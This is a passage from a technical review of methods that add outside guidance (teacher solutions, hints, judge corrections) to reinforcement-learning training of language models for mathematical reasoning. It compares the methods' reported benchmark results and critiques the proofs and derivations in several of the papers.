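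Yan and colleagues prove that their weighted method approaches a stationary point, and that the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ updates. The proof assumes that the sampled gradient is unbiased and that the weights stay between two positive bounds. It also takes the weight out of the average, as if the weight did not depend on the sample. Yan and colleagues state that a denominator of 1 preserves the guarantee. However, a denominator of 1 allows weights arbitrarily close to zero, and the examples above show that the update is biased. The theorem therefore does not cover the update their program makes.

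### What LUFFY's experiments found

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the separate effects of adding outside solutions, using the shaping function, and removing PPO's clipping from the student's own tokens.

| Training data | Shaping | Clipping of own tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | No | Yes | 45.5 |
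| Own answers | Yes | Yes | 42.0 |
| Own answers | No | No | 44.9 |
| Own answers and outside solution | No | Yes | 44.4 |
| Own answers and outside solution | Yes | Yes | 47.8 |
| Own answers and outside solution (LUFFY) | Yes | No | 50.1 |

Adding outside solutions with plain weights did slightly worse than using none. That version improved quickly at first, but the variety of its answers collapsed and it stopped improving. Yan and colleagues explain that training mostly reinforced teacher tokens to which the student already assigned high probability. Outside solutions raised the score only when combined with shaping, and shaping without them lowered it.

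LUFFY also beat supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions (44.1) and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (48.2), which took about 70% more computing time. The paper's main reported gain, 6.4 points, is over the best previously published model, while the gain over its own training run without outside solutions is 4.6 points. The outside solutions made almost no difference on three non-mathematics benchmarks, where LUFFY scored 57.8 and that run scored 57.3.

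Removing the clipping can make training unstable. *MOER* (2026) reports that LUFFY became unstable late in training even at its default settings, with two updates per batch, and collapsed midway through with four. *MOER* also mixes in outside text but clips the student's own tokens, and it remained stable in both cases.

Other groups have found smaller gains or none. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with solutions from a Qwen3 model. LUFFY averaged 44.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks, one point above their version of GRPO. In the video experiments in *Reason in the Words You Speak* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), an adapted LUFFY averaged 51.9, compared with 55.9 for plain GRPO.

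Liu and colleagues did slightly better, averaging 45.6, by having the student write the whole answer. At each step, an extra loss trains the student to give more probability to the token the teacher would write next. The teacher never chooses an executed action, so the GRPO part of the update remains on-policy.

### Hints in the prompt

Nath and colleagues give the student a hint instead of a solution. In their method, Guide-GRPO, the student first tries a problem without help. If all its answers fail, it writes another set with a hint in the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the hints in advance from human solutions, with instructions to suggest a direction without giving away the steps.

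The behaviour policy is now the student itself with a different prompt, so the program can compute its probabilities exactly. The goal is a model that works without hints, which calls for the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,h,\,y_{<t})}, \tag{42}$$

where $h$ is the hint. It appears only in the denominator, because only the behaviour policy saw it.

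Training became unstable when the program left the hint out of the weight's denominator. The weight then starts at 1 for every token, so text that depended on the hint is treated as if the student had written it without the hint. This is the same mistake as logging an operator's order with the agent's own probability.

Even with the correct denominator, training with PPO's clipping diverged after about 50 steps, and removing the clipping fixed the problem. Nath and colleagues argue that training diverged because clipping artificially raises the small weights of hinted answers. But the clipped term in (9) has no gradient, so raising it cannot enlarge an update. A more likely cause is that, at such small weights, only successful answers contribute to the gradient, so nothing offsets the push towards the hinted text.

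Guide-GRPO averaged 51.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.3 for GRPO. With longer answers, the gain was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model but only 0.3 for the smaller one. Giving hints on every problem lowered the smaller model's score to 41.0. Guide-GRPO gives hints only when every unaided attempt fails, and *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) applies the same rule to corrections for software agents.

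A theorem in the paper gives the expected benefit of the hints for a single small update. For a problem that the student solves with probability $p$ and attempts $k$ times, the benefit is proportional to $p(1-p)^k$ times the average advantage of the hinted answers. With eight attempts, the factor $p(1-p)^k$ peaks at 0.043 when $p$ is 11%, and falls to 0.001 when $p$ is 0.1%. By this formula, correctly weighted hints help most on problems that the student sometimes solves, and very little on problems that it almost never solves.

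### Which teacher tokens clipping removes

Some programs weight an outside solution as they do the student's own answers, dividing by its probability under the old student policy. The weight then starts at 1, and PPO's clipping applies as usual. Lee and colleagues examined the effect on models that answer questions about videos, with one of six answers coming from a stronger model.

The outside solution normally has a positive advantage, so clipping stops each of its tokens from contributing to the update once that token's probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.1% reaches this limit at 0.12%, while one that starts above 83% can never reach it. Clipping therefore mainly excludes tokens that the student would not have used itself.

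Over the whole of training, 71.8% of the clipped tokens were words central to the question, such as nouns from the question or the answer options. In one example, the answer depended on recognising a robot, and clipping removed the word "robot". The student got credit for the correct result without learning the observation behind it.

To test whether clipping caused the harm, Lee and colleagues switched it off for selected tokens. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

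| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outside solution, normal clipping | 35.9 |
| No clipping | 40.8 |
| No clipping for a random subset of tokens | 48.4 |
| No clipping for an equal number of important tokens | 52.0 |
| GRPO without outside solutions | 56.0 |
| Outside solution in the student's own words | 58.2 |

Important tokens gained more than random ones, which supports the explanation. But removing all clipping helped less than removing some of it, so clipping also prevented damage. None of the versions with the original solutions matched GRPO without those solutions.

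The last row uses a different remedy, in which the student rewrites the solution before training, for example by changing "a school of fish" to "several fish". At each step, the program multiplies the student's probabilities given the solution by its probabilities without it. This is the same product as in (11), with the solution as the adviser. The rewritten text is still not a sample from the student's policy, but it no longer consists mostly of words the student would be unlikely to produce.

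Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, apply the same idea to an agent that operates a desktop computer. They summarise an expert's successful run as a plan and let the student carry it out, which it did successfully on 88 of 115 tasks. They store those successful runs and, during training, replace one of eight attempts with a stored success only if all eight have failed. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 22.9% to 32.1%, and its rate on tasks kept out of training rose from 5.7% to 10.3%. Mixing in the expert's original runs could do worse than plain GRPO.

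### MInTRL: correcting one step at a time

An outside solution consists entirely of text by another model. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MINTRL*, replace only the step where the student went wrong. Their method, minimal intervention reinforcement learning (MInTRL), works as follows on mathematics problems:

1. The student writes 512 tokens.
2. A judge, which is another language model, looks for the first step with an error that the student cannot repair by continuing.
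3. If it finds one, the program deletes that step and everything after it, and the judge's model writes up to 64 tokens in its place.
4. The student continues from there. The judge reviews each answer at most four times.

For every problem, the student writes eight answers alone and eight under this supervision. The baseline is the average reward of the eight unaided answers. The judge intervenes only during the first 200 of 500 updates, and the rest use ordinary GRPO.

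In one example, the student concluded that a puzzle about trees in a circle had no solution because it had found two contradictory offsets. The judge replaced that conclusion with a remark about the apparent contradiction. The student then worked out that the offsets only had to agree modulo the number of trees, and found the right answer.

The judge can also be wrong. In another example, it rejected a correct sign change, and the student followed the faulty correction to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues therefore base the reward on the final result rather than on agreement with the judge.

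#### A regression without behaviour probabilities

Importance weights would be difficult to use here. Computing them would require the judge's probability for each inserted token. Even the student's own tokens are no longer a fair sample, because the judge deletes some after reading them, which introduces the selection bias of a supervisor who reacts to proposals.

MInTRL instead minimises the squared error in an equation like (32), as OAPL does for stale answers. The current student, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the reference policy, and $\kappa$ again sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it:

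$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\Big(\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} - \hat A(x,y)\Big)^2\Big]. \tag{43}$$

The target for an answer is the same whether or not the judge wrote part of it, so the formula needs no probabilities from the judge.

The first update on a batch is closer to policy gradient than this suggests. Before the student has changed, the log-ratio is zero, and the gradient step is proportional to $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is REINFORCE applied to the whole answer, treating the judge's tokens as the student's own without correction. The squared error restrains later updates, but only weakly at first. With the paper's $\kappa = 0.001$ and an advantage of 0.5, the error reaches zero only when the answer's log-probability has risen by 500.

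#### The constant anchor

The student may assign extremely low probabilities to some of the judge's tokens. A penalty for moving away from the old policy then limits the changes that the correction is meant to produce. MInTRL-Const, a variant of MInTRL, therefore replaces the student's old log-probability for each inserted token with a constant $c$, set to $-0.2$ for mathematics (a probability of 82%) and $-0.1$ for programming.

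Chen and colleagues chose these values from a rough estimate of the log-probability that the judge's model assigns to its own corrections. They call this interpretation heuristic and note that the altered reference is not a proper probability distribution. The other variant, MInTRL-Proxy, keeps the student's own probabilities.

Working out the first gradient step of (43) shows what the constant does. The advantage $\hat A$ becomes

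$$\hat A + \kappa\sum_{s\ \text{inserted}}\big(c-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})\big). \tag{44}$$

The added term is a bonus for answers containing corrections to which the student assigns low probability. If the judge inserts 64 tokens with an average log-probability of $-2$, the bonus is $0.001\times64\times1.8 = 0.115$. If one in eight unaided answers succeeds, a failed answer has an advantage of $-0.125$. Two such corrections raise the total to $+0.105$, so the update makes the failed answer more likely. The constant therefore brings back some imitation of the judge, including on answers where the judge's advice did not help.

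### A large gain for a small model

The table gives average scores on three mathematics competitions for two students, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The judge's model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 43.1 by itself. MENTOR, an earlier method, blends the student's and expert's token probabilities during generation.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| GRPO | 17.7 | 52.7 |
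| Fine-tuning on whole solutions, then GRPO | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| MENTOR | 26.0 | 55.4 |
| MInTRL-Proxy | 29.6 | 51.2 |
| MInTRL-Const | 35.5 | 55.7 |

MInTRL-Const doubled GRPO's score for the smaller student but added only three points for the larger one, where it scored about the same as MENTOR. The larger student had less to learn from the judge, since GRPO alone raised its score well above the judge's. In programming, MInTRL-Const beat GRPO by about 15 points for the smaller student and 7 for the larger.

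The table gives the scores of each method's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. At the end of training, MInTRL-Const's mathematics scores were the same as in the table, but MInTRL-Proxy's score with the larger student had dropped to 47.9, below GRPO's.

The judge makes each update slower, but the extra time does not explain the advantage. In mathematics training with the smaller student, both variants outperformed GRPO even when GRPO trained for the same time or longer. Supervised answers earned more reward than unaided ones, but the gap shrank towards zero over training, as expected if the student learns to manage without the judge.

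#### Which variant works better

Chen and colleagues also let a model correct itself, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as both student and judge and giving only the judge an outline of the solution. The order of the two variants reversed, with MInTRL-Proxy scoring 52.3 and MInTRL-Const 48.5, while GRPO scored 47.3. They attribute the reversal to a stronger student already assigning the corrections fairly high probability, which makes its own probabilities a better reference than a constant.

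The student's strength cannot be the whole explanation, because MInTRL-Proxy also scored higher with the weak 1.7-billion-parameter student, at 36.8 against 34.8, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced the usual judge. The constant had been estimated for the usual judge, so it may have suited DeepSeek-V4-Flash less well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better at mathematics, with a score of 51.3, but it did not consistently produce better students.

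### How much outside text helps

The comparison with GRPO changes both the data and the objective. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied only the amount of outside text, by changing the maximum number of reviews and the maximum length of each correction. They compared the results with a run that used the same regression objective without a judge.

Both variants did best when the judge wrote roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens, averaged over training. With more outside text, the benefit shrank, and at the highest levels the student did worse than with no help.

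Chen and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. Corrections reveal successful answers that the student would rarely reach, but the student can learn only from answers that are not too unlikely under its own policy. They prove that if idealised corrections always insert the best token, and the student gives each such token a probability of at least $\nu$, then $N$ inserted tokens can reveal answers up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times rarer than those it would normally find.

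This bound doesn't predict the peak. For a single correction of 64 tokens, even $\nu = 0.5$ gives a factor of about $10^{19}$. The analysis also assumes, rather than shows, that there is a limit to what the student can learn from.

Two simpler causes could contribute. The update treats inserted tokens as the student's own, so the more tokens the judge inserts, the more the student is trained to imitate a judge that can be weaker than the trained student. More reviews also give the judge more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and more frequent corrections may have a different effect from longer ones.

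### A bias–variance theory of guidance

Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, try to derive the right amount of help from theory. They describe guidance as a change to the prompt, after which the student writes the answer itself. Their method combines two gradient estimates, one from ordinary answers and one from guided answers:

$$\hat g = (1-\lambda)\,\hat g_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\hat g_{\text{guided}}. \tag{45}$$

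The theory rests on four assumptions:

- The log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, with gradients of bounded size.
- The total variation distance between guided and unguided answers is at most $\delta$ throughout training.
- Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The average squared size of the estimate is at most $\sigma_0^2 + \lambda^2R_{\max}^2\delta^2T$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the ordinary GRPO estimate.

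From these they derive a bound of $\lambda R_{\max}\delta\sqrt T$ on the bias. They conclude that guidance helps when $\delta^2T \ll \sigma_0^2$ (with rewards of at most 1), meaning that the squared bias is small compared with the noise. The recommended share of guidance is

$$\lambda^\ast = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+R_{\max}^2\delta^2T}. \tag{46}$$

#### Errors in the derivation

In the bias bound, $T$ is the number of tokens in an answer, but in the convergence theorem and in the prediction that guidance starts to hurt late in training, it is the number of updates. A longer training run doesn't make the answers longer, so the bound doesn't support that prediction.

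The recommended share is also twice what the paper's own error bound implies. That bound is $\lambda^2B + (1-\lambda)^2\sigma_0^2 + \lambda^2(\sigma_0^2+B)$, with $B = R_{\max}^2\delta^2T$, and its minimum is at

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2\,(\sigma_0^2+B)}.$$

With no bias, this gives one half, as expected when averaging two independent, equally noisy estimates. Formula (46) gives 1, which discards the ordinary answers.

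The experiments do not make up for this. Torres and colleagues report an average of 60.8 on six mathematics benchmarks for their weighting, compared with 57.4 for LUFFY and 55.0 for GRPO. But their claim of 31% less computing time rests on a table that supposedly shows the computing time needed to reach 50% on a competition benchmark, and no method in that table scores above 36.7%.

#### Do LUFFY and MInTRL fit the theory?

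LUFFY trains the student on the teacher's solution as the answer, although Torres and colleagues list it as a special case in which the prompt contains that solution. MInTRL doesn't fit that description either, because the judge writes part of the answer. Guide-GRPO comes closest, since the student writes every token after reading a hint, but it corrects for the hint with importance weights, which the theory's guided estimate doesn't use.

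The distance $\delta$ is also a poor measure of help for both methods because it compares whole answers. The student would practically never write DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so $\delta$ would be close to 1 for LUFFY. In MInTRL, one short correction can produce an answer that the student would almost never have written. If the judge corrects nearly every supervised answer, $\delta$ is again close to 1, whether the judge's tokens make up 2% of the text or half of it. The theory therefore cannot explain a peak at 2% to 4%.

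Its broad advice to reduce guidance over time does agree with practice. LUFFY's outside solutions lose their advantage as the student improves, and MInTRL stops its interventions after 200 updates. Liu and colleagues tested this directly and got an average of 45.6 when they reduced the weight of their teacher's suggestions during training, compared with 44.1 when they kept the weight fixed.

In the theory, guidance is helpful if it brings the estimate closer to the on-policy gradient, which doesn't always match what helps the student learn. Suppose a student has a single parameter, the log-odds of success, and solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. The true gradient is $0.001\times0.999$, or about 0.001. When every answer fails, GRPO's estimate is zero, which is off by only about 0.001. An update of 0.5 from an outside solution is off by about 0.5, so it is far worse by this standard,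 even though it is the one that would teach the student to solve the problem.
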